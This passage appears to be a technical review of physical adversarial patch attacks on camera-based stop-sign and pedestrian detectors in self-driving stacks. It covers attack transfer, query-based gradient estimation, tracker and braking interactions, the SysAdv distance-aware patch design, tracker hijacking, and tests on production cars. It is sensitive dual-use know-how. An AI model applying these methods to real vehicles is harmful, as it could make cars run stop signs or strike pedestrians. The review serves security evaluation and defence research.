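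Transfer is erratic. Chen and colleagues photographed their three printed signs from 15 positions and ran the photographs through seven detectors that they had not used in the calculation. With one sign, six of the seven detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found it in 12. With another, one detector missed the stop sign every time, while two others found it every time. Chen and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to the repeated small adjustments in their method, which can fit a pattern too closely to one network. Attackers try to prevent this by computing the patch on several networks at once, and a fair transfer test would try several substitutes.

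The remaining option is to send the target many slightly different images and watch how its scores change. One version, simultaneous perturbation, nudges every pixel up or down at random and then nudges each one the opposite way:

estimated gradient = ( s(p + cΔ) − s(p − cΔ) ) / 2c × Δ

Here s is the score the attacker wants to change, Δ is a random list of +1s and −1s, and c is the size of the nudge. If the score rises in one direction and falls in the other, the attacker knows roughly which way to move. A single estimate is inaccurate, so the software averages many. Another version, the square attack, tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients.

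Query attacks require an attacker who can see scores and make many queries. Averaging over views increases the number of queries needed. With 10 random directions, 50 views and 500 rounds, the formula above gives 500,000 queries, which would take about 14 hours on a bench at ten queries a second. That many queries is not feasible for an attacker who has to print a new sign and drive past it each time.

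### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

In 2017, researchers did not yet know whether a printed pattern could fool a sign detector in a moving car. That question has long been settled, but the exchange over it shows how much a result can depend on the way researchers compute and control an attack.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, attacked the YOLO detector with three standard methods, printed the altered stop signs on A4 paper, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the clean prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, the attack had almost no effect, as the detector found 27% of the altered prints and 28% of the clean ones. The researchers also drove towards altered signs with a camera on the windscreen and rarely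 saw an error. They concluded that a car would read the sign correctly in most frames and could take a majority vote.

None of the three methods averaged over views, so the patterns' sensitivity to distance is not surprising. The detector also missed 72% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. But one set of the coarser patterns that the group had computed against a sign classifier worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could design a pattern that works in most viewing conditions.

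Eykholt's stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign from many positions. In October 2017, the Illinois group responded with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), which tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on pictures and videos from Eykholt's team. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The group gave no frame counts, saying that the effect was too strong to need statistics.

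Their explanation was that a classifier had been the wrong target. Eykholt's team had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it, which removes most of the effect of distance and tilt. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern reaches the network shifted and at varying sizes. The classifier also worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, so an attack had to change fewer pixels.

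These were fair criticisms, but the experiment tested something narrower than its title suggests. Eykholt's team had computed the stickers for a small classifier, so showing them to YOLO tested whether the attack transferred, not how YOLO would respond to a pattern computed for it. The team later answered part of the cropping objection by cropping their pictures at random. One of their two classifiers then gave the attacker's chosen label in 70% of cases on average and some wrong label in 90%. For the other, the figures were 60% and 100%.

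By December 2017, according to Pavlitska and colleagues, the sceptics had made altered signs of their own that fooled Faster R-CNN and transferred to YOLO, although the physical versions needed large, obvious changes. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), the sceptics still wrote that Faster R-CNN reliably detects their rivals' signs.

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues filmed altered stop signs, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the frame. YOLO v2 missed a full-size poster of an altered sign in 202 of 236 frames indoors (85.6%) and 156 of 215 outdoors (72.5%). It missed a sign with two stickers in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the alterations, missed the poster in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors, and the sign with stickers in 58.9% and 18.9%. Their attack for creating false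 detections was less consistent, with stickers on a wall and a cupboard making YOLO v2 report nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

Chen and colleagues ran the more convincing test. In a car park, they stood each printed sign beside a real stop sign and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph. Both signs were in the same frames, so poor light or excessive distance could not explain a failure to detect only the altered one. In the first video, Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in all 405 frames but recognised the altered one as a stop sign in only one. It labelled the altered sign a person in 190 frames and detected nothing there in the other 214. In the other two videos, of 445 and 367 frames, it detected the real sign in every frame but never recognised the altered one.

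Lu and colleagues were right about the stickers they examined, but they were wrong to suspect that a detector's structure would protect it. Their argument about voting over frames concerns the software that processes the detector's output, which Eykholt's group agreed it had not tested.

### Printed tests from 2025 and 2026

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, used a QCar, a small research vehicle with its own camera and computer. They photographed the surroundings with the car's camera, pasted German traffic signs into the photographs, and trained two versions of the YOLOv5 detector on the composite images. They computed patches on the larger version and ran the smaller one on the car, so the patches had to transfer between two similar models trained on the same images.

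Their patches are "naturalistic", meaning an image generator draws them. The calculation adjusts the generator's input rather than the pixels, so the patch keeps some resemblance to a picture of an animal. The researchers fixed each patch to a stop sign in three sizes and three places. At each of five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 metres, they recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds with the car and sign stationary. They repeated the tests with plain white and black squares. The table below shows the average changes in confidence for the largest size, with the mean of the five distances in the last row.

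| Distance | Confidence, clean sign | White square | Black square | "Peacock" patch | "Dog" patch | "Bear" patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.270 | −0.232 | −0.359 | −0.323 | −0.358 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.243 | −0.264 | −0.293 | −0.307 | −0.301 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.132 | −0.079 | −0.035 | −0.147 | −0.142 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.092 | −0.041 | −0.106 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.010 | −0.004 |
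| Mean | 0.81 | −0.159 | −0.148 | −0.158 | −0.166 | −0.182 |

At 0.30 metres, the computed patches lowered the detector's confidence clearly more than the plain squares did, but most of their effect still came from covering part of the sign. At 0.60 metres, the black square lowered confidence more than any computed patch. D'Urso and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that other researchers include plain squares in their tests. They reported confidence but not miss rates, and a fall from 0.78 to 0.42 may or may not make the detector miss the sign, depending on its threshold.

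In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make a patch that transfers between less closely related detectors. They computed one patch, AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each detector during the calculation. They measured success by the fall in mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it draws false or badly placed boxes. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the three detectors tested averaged 50.5 with plain white patches and 28.3 with AdvAD. That average includes white-box results for YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, since the patch was computed on them. SSD, the only detector not used in the calculation, scored 52.1 with white patches, 37.5 with an earlier patch called AdvPatch, and 32.1 with AdvAD.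 AdvAD therefore transfers, but the evidence comes from one unseen detector and digital images. The researchers also photographed printed patches on vehicles and people, indoors and outdoors, but showed only example pictures, without success rates.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports tests in which volunteers wore printed patches 24 centimetres square in front of a surveillance-style system, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The attack worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. Repeated trials are better than a single video, but 20 is still few. If 18 succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

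In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taped an A4 print of their patch to the chest of a person standing still, and filmed from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. With a blank sheet instead, the detector found the person with confidence above 0.9. With the patch, it missed the person for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds. With three older patches, it missed the person for between 5 and 12 frames. The longest run of missed frames is a useful measure because scattered misses matter less than one long one, but its significance depends on speed. A car at 7 km/h covers about 4.5 metres in 2.3 seconds, while a car at 30 mph covers the same distance in a third of a second. Cao and colleagues concentrated on close range because they considered misses farther away unlikely to be dangerous. This is reasonable at 7 km/h, but a car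 at 30 mph has to detect the person from at least 15 metres away.

### How a weak patch can look strong

A miss counts against a detector only if it would have found the unaltered object. At 1.5 metres in Lu's first experiment, the detector missed 73% of the signs altered by the most effective method and 72% of the clean prints. Without the figure for clean prints, a tester could have mistaken this for a powerful attack. The 2018 detector test by Eykholt's group lacks this comparison because it reports the number of missed frames only for altered signs. The group's 2017 method was stricter, since it excluded views in which the classifier misread the clean sign.

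No two approaches in a moving car are identical, so the tester can either match frames by distance or place a real sign beside the altered one, as Chen and colleagues did. The real sign also controls for changes in the weather between runs.

A clean sign is not a sufficient control, because any object stuck to a sign hides part of it. The bag that Gilmer and colleagues suggested putting over the sign would hide all of it. To learn whether the computed pattern matters, the tester also needs a plain patch and a random one of the same size in the same place. Cao and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least one person in it had no detection box touching them, and random patches alone scored between 16% and 23% on that measure.

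The choice of measure can also make a small effect look large. An attack usually counts as successful if, for every predicted box, the area it shares with the true box is less than half of the area the two cover together. An attack can therefore count as successful even if the detector draws a box around a pedestrian's head and shoulders, although a car would probably still brake for it. Cao and colleagues computed an older type of patch, T-SEA, on YOLO v2 and tried it on Faster R-CNN. By the usual rule, it succeeded 32.4% of the time, against 17.0% for random patches. By their stricter rule, the figures were 26.0% and 23.1%. Most of T-SEA's apparent advantage came from boxes that were badly placed but still touched the person.

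The detector's confidence threshold also affects how strong an attack appears. Chen and colleagues lowered their detector's threshold from 50% to 30%, so it reported more signs and was harder to attack. When Eykholt's group tested transfer to Faster R-CNN, they used software with a default threshold of 80%, which makes a hiding attack look stronger. A tester should use the car's threshold.

In many tests, the camera faces the sign almost straight on. Of the 15 indoor positions in Chen's experiment, 11 were within 15 degrees of head-on, and only one was at 60 degrees, where every pattern failed. More positions at the side would have lowered the overall success rates. A sign three metres to the side of the camera's path appears at about 11 degrees from 15 metres away and 31 degrees from 5 metres away, and a bend in the road or another lane increases the angle. The University of Maryland's *Physical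 adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system*, a 2022 news item, describes an experiment by Wei Jia and colleagues that covered a wider range of conditions, with distances up to 30 metres, angles up to 60 degrees on both sides, and sunny, cloudy and night-time settings.

Averaging over distance can hide large differences between patches. In the QCar results, the "peacock" patch and the white square have the same mean effect, a drop of 0.16, but the patch is much stronger than the square at 0.30 metres and much weaker at 0.90. The means alone would suggest that the computed pattern was useless, despite its advantage at the nearest distance. The number of pixels on the sign also matters. Ji and colleagues photographed A4 prints from 0.5 to 1.5 metres and found that success fell with distance, but they pointed out that their prints were much smaller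 than real signs. A real sign would appear the same size to the camera from farther away.

Eykholt's group reported running the same videos through both detectors, but calculated the success rates from different numbers of frames: 236 for YOLO v2 and 220 for Faster R-CNN in one case, and 230 and 249 in another. The differences are too small to change the overall result, but they make it unclear which frames were counted.

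Sitawarin and colleagues printed altered traffic signs on posters 30 inches square and drove towards them at about 10 mph, starting roughly 80 feet away, with a camera behind the windscreen. They passed every fifth frame to a two-stage system that looked for circular shapes and then classified whatever it found. In the introduction, they give a success rate of over 95%, defined as the number of frames classified as the target divided by the total number of frames. But in the results section, they report that 95.74% "of the detected frames" received the target label.

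These are the same quantity only if the first stage found the sign in every frame. Otherwise:

share of all frames = share of frames with a detection × 95.74%

If the first stage found the sign in half of the frames, the attack succeeded in 47.9% of all frames. The paper gives no frame counts, but the driving speed and distance allow a rough estimate. At 10 mph, 80 feet takes about 5.5 seconds, and taking every fifth frame of a 30-frame-per-second video gives about 33 frames for each approach. The researchers tested two signs of this type, which makes about 65 frames if they drove past each one once. The 95.74% figure matches 45 successes in 47 frames. If those were the counts, the attack succeeded in 45 of about 65 frames, or about 69%. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the speed was approximate and the number of approaches is a guess.

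Both denominators are valid. Dividing by detected frames measures how well the pattern fools the classifier, while dividing by all frames measures how often the whole recognition system gives the false label. For a hiding attack, however, leaving out frames without a detection would exclude the attack's successes. In the same test, company logos altered to pass for traffic signs received the target label in only 56.60% of detected frames, although the paper's abstract gives success rates above 95%. A tester can prevent this confusion by publishing four counts for each distance: frames recorded, frames with any detection of the sign, frames with the correct label and frames with the attacker's label.

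## Following a missed sign through tracking, planning and braking

To tell whether a patch matters in a modular stack, the tester has to know for how many frames in a row the detector misses the sign, and how far the car is from the stop line when this happens.

### How a tracker confirms and drops a sign

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual tracker design. The tracker adds an object to its list after the detector finds it in H consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms, and deletes it after R consecutive frames without a matching detection. While the object is on the list, a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements) predicts where it should appear next and corrects the estimate with each new detection. The planner works from the tracker's list, so a sign that the detector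 misses for fewer than R frames still counts as present.

The settings vary widely. Among driving stacks with public code, Baidu's Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, and Autoware uses H = 3 and R = 5. Jia and colleagues followed earlier research that suggests 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, which is 4 and 40 frames at 20 frames a second.

If each frame were an independent draw with the same chance of a miss, the probability that six given frames in a row are all misses would be that chance to the sixth power:

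0.60⁶ = 0.047, or 4.7%

0.98⁶ = 0.89, or 89%

With R = 40, a 98% miss rate gives only a 45% chance of missing the sign in 40 given frames in a row, and a 60% miss rate gives about one chance in 750 million. An approach contains many overlapping runs of frames, so the chance that at least one run is all misses is higher. Over 30 frames, a 60% miss rate gives a 43% chance of at least one run of six misses. A patch can also stop the tracker from confirming the sign. At a 60% miss rate, the detector finds the sign in four given frames in a row only 2.6% of the time.

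For a camera running at 30 frames a second, R is 60. Jia and colleagues argued that an attack that only hides an object would need a success rate above 98%, since a single detection among the 60 frames restarts the count. They concluded that no existing attack was good enough. But an average success rate is a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed for 60 frames in a row, because real frames are not independent. At 35 mph and 20 frames a second, the car moves only 0.78 metres between frames. The sign's size, angle and lighting hardly change, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

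Recorded approaches show this clustering. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) digitally applied three kinds of patch to a stop sign and plotted the detector's output as a vehicle approached. The detector found the sign steadily from a distance, then lost it abruptly at a certain range and detected it only occasionally after that. A 60% miss rate over 20 frames could therefore mean 12 misses in a row, which always deletes the sign when R = 6, or scattered misses that never delete it. Testers need to publish the sequence of detections and misses along with the distances.

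### The part of the approach that matters

A car that brakes steadily from speed v at deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers

braking distance = (v/a) × (v/2) = v²/2a

A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) needs 20 metres to stop if it brakes hard at 6 m/s², and 36 metres at a gentler 3.4 m/s². The last two columns of the table add the distance the car covers in R frames at 20 frames a second. They show where consecutive misses must occur for the tracker to delete a confirmed sign just before the car must brake hard.

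| Speed | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Braking distance at 3.4 m/s² | Misses needed, R = 6 | Misses needed, R = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m | from 14 m to 10 m | from 33 m to 10 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m | from 19 m to 15 m | from 42 m to 15 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m | from 25 m to 20 m | from 52 m to 20 m |

A patch that hides the sign only within the braking distance usually comes too late, because the tracker has already confirmed the sign and the car is braking. A patch that works only from far away (how far depends on the car's speed) also fails, because the detector finds the sign afterwards and the tracker needs only H frames to confirm it. With H = 4, a car at 35 mph travels about 3 metres in that time.

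The argument about close range holds only if a car that has started to stop finishes stopping. In the stack that Shen and colleagues built for their 2022 review, the planner speeds up again if the sign disappears from the tracker's list. Stopping from 35 mph at 6 m/s² takes 2.6 seconds, but a tracker with R = 6 deletes a missing sign after 0.3 seconds. In such a stack, a patch that works only at close range could cancel a stop already under way. The tester should check whether the planner keeps to a stop once it has started or re-evaluates it in every frame.

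Detecting the sign again late in the approach can also slow the car without preventing a violation. If a car at 35 mph starts braking at 6 m/s² only 12 metres from the stop line, it crosses the line at about 22 mph and stops 8 metres beyond it. A simple count of violations doesn't distinguish this from driving through at full speed, so the test should also record the speed at the line.

### Filmed misses in a simulated car

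The main study of this question is by Wang and colleagues (2023), whose stop-sign approach was the opening example. They printed full-size signs carrying earlier attacks, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this range into nine bands, ran at least 400 frames from each through the detector, and recorded the share in which it found the sign.

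They then applied those rates in SVL, a driving simulator. The simulator supplied a correct detection of the stop sign in each frame, and the software randomly discarded detections at the miss rate measured from the film for the car's current distance. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a lane-following planner from Apollo, and standard controllers for steering and speed. The simulated car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, from varying starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

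Wang's group tested three attacks, RP2 (by Eykholt's group), SIB (by Zhao and colleagues) and FTE (by Wei Jia and colleagues), in five combinations with four detectors. None of the combinations caused a violation at any speed. The group had to rebuild RP2 and FTE because their developers could not supply the code, but under the original conditions the rebuilt RP2 reached 61.0%, close to the published 63.5%. For SIB, the group used the original images, which had a success rate of only 5.2% against Faster R-CNN, so that combination barely tested the car.

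RP2's 71.2% success rate against YOLO v2 overstates the attack's effect. The figure is an unweighted average over nine distance bands, and YOLO v2 could not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Calculated the same way, the miss rate for the clean sign is 66.4%, so the attack added about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. For this attack, much of the gap between component and system results exists because the component score has no clean-sign control.

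FTE had a larger effect, but in the wrong place. The table gives YOLO v5's miss rates for a clean sign, the original FTE pattern, and the redesigned pattern described below.

| Distance | Clean sign | Original FTE | Redesigned FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
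| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |

At 35 mph the car has to start braking about 20 metres from the line. The original pattern hid the sign well beyond 30 metres, but the detector found the sign in 88% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, which was enough to confirm it in time.

### Designing the patch around the approach

Wang and colleagues made two corrections to how attackers compute these patches, and called the result SysAdv. Both concern the sign sizes used in the average over views.

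Earlier attackers drew those sizes uniformly, giving a sign 30 pixels wide the same weight as one 100 pixels wide. A real approach does not produce sizes that way. In a pinhole camera, an object of width L at distance D has a width in the image of

s = fL / D

where f is the focal length in pixels. If the car starts at distance D₀ and travels at constant speed v while the camera records η frames a second, it has recorded F frames by the time it reaches distance D:

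F = (D₀ − D) × η/v = (D₀ − fL/s) × η/v

The derivative of F with respect to s gives the number of frames for each pixel of size:

dF/ds = ηfL / (v s²)

The frequency of each size s is therefore proportional to 1/s². With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide appears 25 pixels wide at 30 metres, 50 at 15 metres and 100 at 7.5 metres. The car travels 15 metres while the sign grows from 25 to 50 pixels, but only 7.5 metres while it grows from 50 to 100. Uniform sampling reverses these proportions, putting two thirds of the practice pictures in the 50 to 100 pixel range, where the car covers a third of the distance. SysAdv instead draws sizes according to the 1/s² distribution.

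The other correction computes the patch for the distances at which hiding the sign can affect the car. These run from the braking distance to the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign. Covering fewer sign sizes in the image also makes the calculation easier. In simulation, an RP2 patch computed for signs between 30 and 100 pixels wide succeeded in 68.3% of frames at 10 to 15 metres and 81.1% at 15 to 20 metres. A patch computed for 30 to 416 pixels succeeded in 0% and 1.0% of frames at those distances. It succeeded in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres, but this is within the braking distance, where hiding the sign no longer helps the attack.

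With new printed signs and the same procedure, the violation rates were:

| Detector and attack | Speed | Original attack | Size correction only | Range correction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0%; 10% with extra smoothing |
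| YOLO v5, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The rise averaged around 70 percentage points but varied greatly with speed, and YOLO v5, the newest of the three detectors, was still hard to defeat at 25 mph, the lowest speed. At that speed the car can wait until it is 10 metres from the sign before braking, and by then the detector has processed close-range images of it. The redesigned pattern hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. Adding the total-variation penalty raised that figure to 42.1% but lowered the rate between 20 and 25 metres from 93.4% to 23.8%, and the car ran the sign in one run out of ten.

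The table leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues included only combinations in which the car never ran a clean sign. That was the right rule, but it implies that the car sometimes ran clean signs in the missing combinations, and their earlier table lists no such violations at any speed. Such violations are likely for YOLO v2 at 30 mph, because its detection rates in the filmed footage show that it seldom found the clean sign before the car had to brake.

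### Other trackers and other speeds

Wang's group also varied the tracker and the braking for YOLO v5 at 35 mph. Under hard braking, the original FTE pattern caused no violations with any of the three trackers. SysAdv caused violations in 100% of runs with Apollo's settings, 90% with Autoware's, and 100% with the tracker that keeps a sign for 40 frames. Under gentle braking, the original pattern caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware's, while SysAdv caused them in 100% with both. Across all six combinations of tracker and braking, SysAdv averaged 98% and the original pattern averaged 18%.

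The 40-frame tracker deletes a sign only after two full seconds of misses, but this probably didn't help because the tracker hadn't recognised the sign in the first place. It needed four detections in a row to do so, and these almost never occurred before the braking point. SysAdv hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, and the detector had trouble finding even a clean sign farther out.

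The gentle-braking results need more caution because the patch may not have caused some of the violations. A car braking gently should start to slow 36 metres from the line, where YOLO v5 detected a clean sign in about a quarter of frames. Wang and colleagues compared the two patterns under these settings but did not test a clean sign.

Shen and colleagues had run a similar test in 2022 and found almost the opposite effect of speed. They tested RP2, SIB and ShapeShifter (the printed signs by Chen's group) on a simulated stack with H = 4, R = 40 and braking at 3.4 m/s². They tried speeds from 10 to 30 mph in several kinds of light and weather, with ten runs for each configuration. Only ShapeShifter caused violations. With ShapeShifter, the car ran the sign every time at 10 mph but always stopped at 15 mph and above.

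The braking calculation explains both results. ShapeShifter worked best within 10 metres, after the tracker had confirmed the sign. At 10 mph the car needs 3 metres to stop and covers 9 metres in 40 frames, so if the misses begin 12 metres from the sign, the tracker deletes it before the car has to brake. At 15 mph the misses have to begin at 20 metres. A patch that works at close range is therefore most dangerous to a slow car, while SysAdv, which works at longer range, is most dangerous to a fast one, so testing at a single speed could miss either danger.

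Shen's group also recorded the highest success rate over any 50 consecutive frames, which should reflect sustained misses better than an overall average. At 10 mph, RP2 and SIB both scored 100% on this measure but caused no violations. Evaluations therefore need to report the distance from the sign along with the length of a run of misses.

When another version of the stack also gave the tracker stop signs stored in a detailed map, the car stopped in front of the ShapeShifter sign even at 10 mph. Wang's later car had no map, so its violation rates apply to junctions that the map does not record or to cars that do not use one. Many production cars are also harder to attack because they keep a recognised sign in memory until they pass it, as Wang and colleagues found in their 2024 study of commercial systems.

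### How far to trust the simulated violations

The main weakness of the 2023 experiment is that it discards detections at random. This reproduces the filmed miss rate in each band but not the order of the misses. Real misses tend to cluster, so independent draws probably underestimate how often a moderately effective patch causes a long run of misses. They also break up runs of successful detections, which makes it harder for the tracker to confirm a sign. The experiment could therefore understate or overstate the patch's effect. The group could have reduced this error by replaying the filmed sequences in order, matched to the car's distance.

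The small samples affect the individual rates more than the headline result. No violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, but the original attacks produced none in 150 runs across the five combinations and three speeds. The individual SysAdv rates are less precise, since a rate of 40% means violations in four of ten runs.

The simulation also used a simple scene, one San Francisco street at noon in sunshine with no cross traffic. Crossing the line there is a traffic violation, not a crash, and a real driving system might brake for a vehicle in the junction even if it missed the sign. YOLO v2, v3 and v5 are old detectors by 2026 standards, and the attacker had white-box access to each. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the effect on real vehicles remained unknown.

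The finding that older attacks have no system-level effect does not extend to pedestrians. In the same study, the simulated car hit a person wearing an earlier adversarial T-shirt in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned shirt raised this to 82%. At 35 mph with YOLO v2, the car hit the person in every run with either shirt. The study did not report collisions with a person in an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions would have happened without the adversarial patterns.

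### What later tests add

Wu and colleagues tested a SysAdv patch again in 2026, mainly to evaluate a defence. Their simulated car confirmed a stop sign after three detections within a short period, two of them consecutive, and then started a fixed stopping procedure. With a clean sign, it stopped before the line at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch and no defence, it did worse as speed rose. At 40 km/h (25 mph), it missed the stop in over half of the runs at one patch brightness setting, and in more than 10% even when the patch fully matched the surrounding light. Running the detector less often made little difference to the undefended car. These results confirm that a patch designed for the approach can defeat a complete stack and that speed affects the outcome, and they suggest that 25 mph is not a safe speed for every stack.

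Their outdoor test is less favourable to the attacker. They fixed a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. It then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, all frames between 8 and 4, and 46% within 4 metres. A car travelling at 40 km/h takes about 0.7 seconds to cover those first 8 metres, which at 20 frames a second gives the detector 14 frames in which to detect the sign. The simulated car needed three, so the simulated patch presumably worked from farther away than the printed one. A larger sign or a sharper camera might extend the printed patch's range, but the patch as tested would probably not have made the simulated car miss the stop.

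The effect of an attack also depends heavily on the rule that connects detection to braking. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 simulation study, the car drove at 85 km/h and braked as soon as the detector reported a stop sign with enough confidence. It stopped correctly for a clean sign but passed the attacked one, and its final position was 14.6 metres farther on. With no tracker, one confident detection is enough to start braking. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to suppress every early detection, while a single false detection could stop the car.

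*RACF* (2026) timed the attack to the braking phase. Its software waited until the detector had found the stop sign reliably, then overlaid a patch for between half a second and three seconds. At about 20 frames a second, that is 10 to 60 frames, a range that spans both short and long tracker memories. But success depended mostly on how much of the sign the patch covered, so the main trials used patches covering at least 90% of it. This is a useful test of how a driving system copes when a sign disappears, but it provides little evidence about the printed pattern, since a blank sheet of that size might have the same effect. The timing also differs from that of a real patch, which is already on the sign when the car first sees it.

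Appearing attacks also depend on range, but the tracker's settings favour them. With H = 4 and R = 40, four consecutive false detections create a sign that lasts for two seconds. Even so, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* that older patterns of this kind never made a simulated car stop. Their own pattern, DiffSign, did so in all ten runs. They made it with an image generator, producing pictures that detectors identify as stop signs but most people do not. In a physical comparison on YOLO v3, the older SIB pattern worked only from about 15 metres away, while DiffSign worked from 30. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference in stopping to this range, because a car that detects a false sign late has too little time to respond. Poor transfer between detectors may also have contributed.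 SIB fooled YOLO v3, the detector it was computed on, in 98.6% of digital images, but averaged only 17.0% across eight detectors.

Few researchers have tested whether such effects persist when a car combines several sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against sensor fusion. Lidar provides an independent measurement of a pedestrian, so the collision rates from camera-only simulations probably overstate the danger to a car that has lidar.

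### Turning the tracker against the car

An attacker can also exploit the Kalman filter's predictions, which takes far fewer frames than hiding an object until the tracker deletes it. Jia and colleagues call their method tracker hijacking. A patch on the back of a vehicle makes the detector replace the correct bounding box with a similar one slightly to the side. The shifted box is close enough for the tracker to match it to the vehicle's existing track, so the filter estimates that the vehicle is moving sideways. By the time the patch stops working, the predicted position is too far from the real vehicle for the tracker to match them. The tracker continues the false track for up to R frames and needs H new detections before it lists the real vehicle again.

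Depending on the direction of the shift, a parked car can seem to pull out in front, or a car ahead can seem to leave the lane. On 20 clips of recorded driving, the attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. A longer R helps this attack because the false path lasts longer. With R set to two seconds, a phantom car could stay in the planner's list long enough to trigger an emergency stop. Jia and colleagues changed the recorded images digitally and measured the tracker's output, so they did not show that a printed patch could shift the box so precisely on a moving vehicle, or that a car would brake.

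## Testing cars that are on sale

Testers can buy or rent a production car and drive it past a printed sign, which avoids the simplifications of a simulator. But because the car's software is closed, they have to develop the patch on a different model and rely on it also working on the car's. They can judge the result only from the dashboard, messages on the car's internal data network, or how the car drives.

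### Hiding signs from four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues, whose 2024 study also counted the brands that read signs, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. UC Irvine, in a 2025 press release, called the study the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling car brands. The researchers computed three published hiding attacks on each of two substitute models and drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph. They tested 30 of the 48 possible combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, presumably because not every car could read both signs.

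Two of the 30 combinations worked, both on one car's stop-sign function. This is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for the same attacks in the papers that introduced them. Part of the drop comes from transferring the attacks to detectors they weren't built for, since the attackers in those papers usually had the detector's weights. The way success is measured also contributes. Most papers on hiding attacks count the frames in which a detector misses the sign, but a driver cares whether the car recognises the sign at any point while passing it.

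The average is a poor guide to the risk for any one model of car. The two combinations that worked did so every time. An attacker who owned the affected car could have tried all six patches, one for each pairing of the three attacks with the two substitutes, and kept the ones that worked. None of the six worked on the other tested cars, though a patch made for one of those cars might.

Three runs per combination are also very few. A combination that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one that succeeds in all three could have a rate as low as 37%. The 28 failed combinations together are much stronger evidence than any one alone.

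The low speed probably helped the cars detect the signs. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, so a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 400 frames. At 30 mph, it records 67. If detecting the sign in one frame is enough for the car to register it, a hiding patch has to work in every frame. In most of these cars, one detection was nearly enough.

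### Signs that stay in memory

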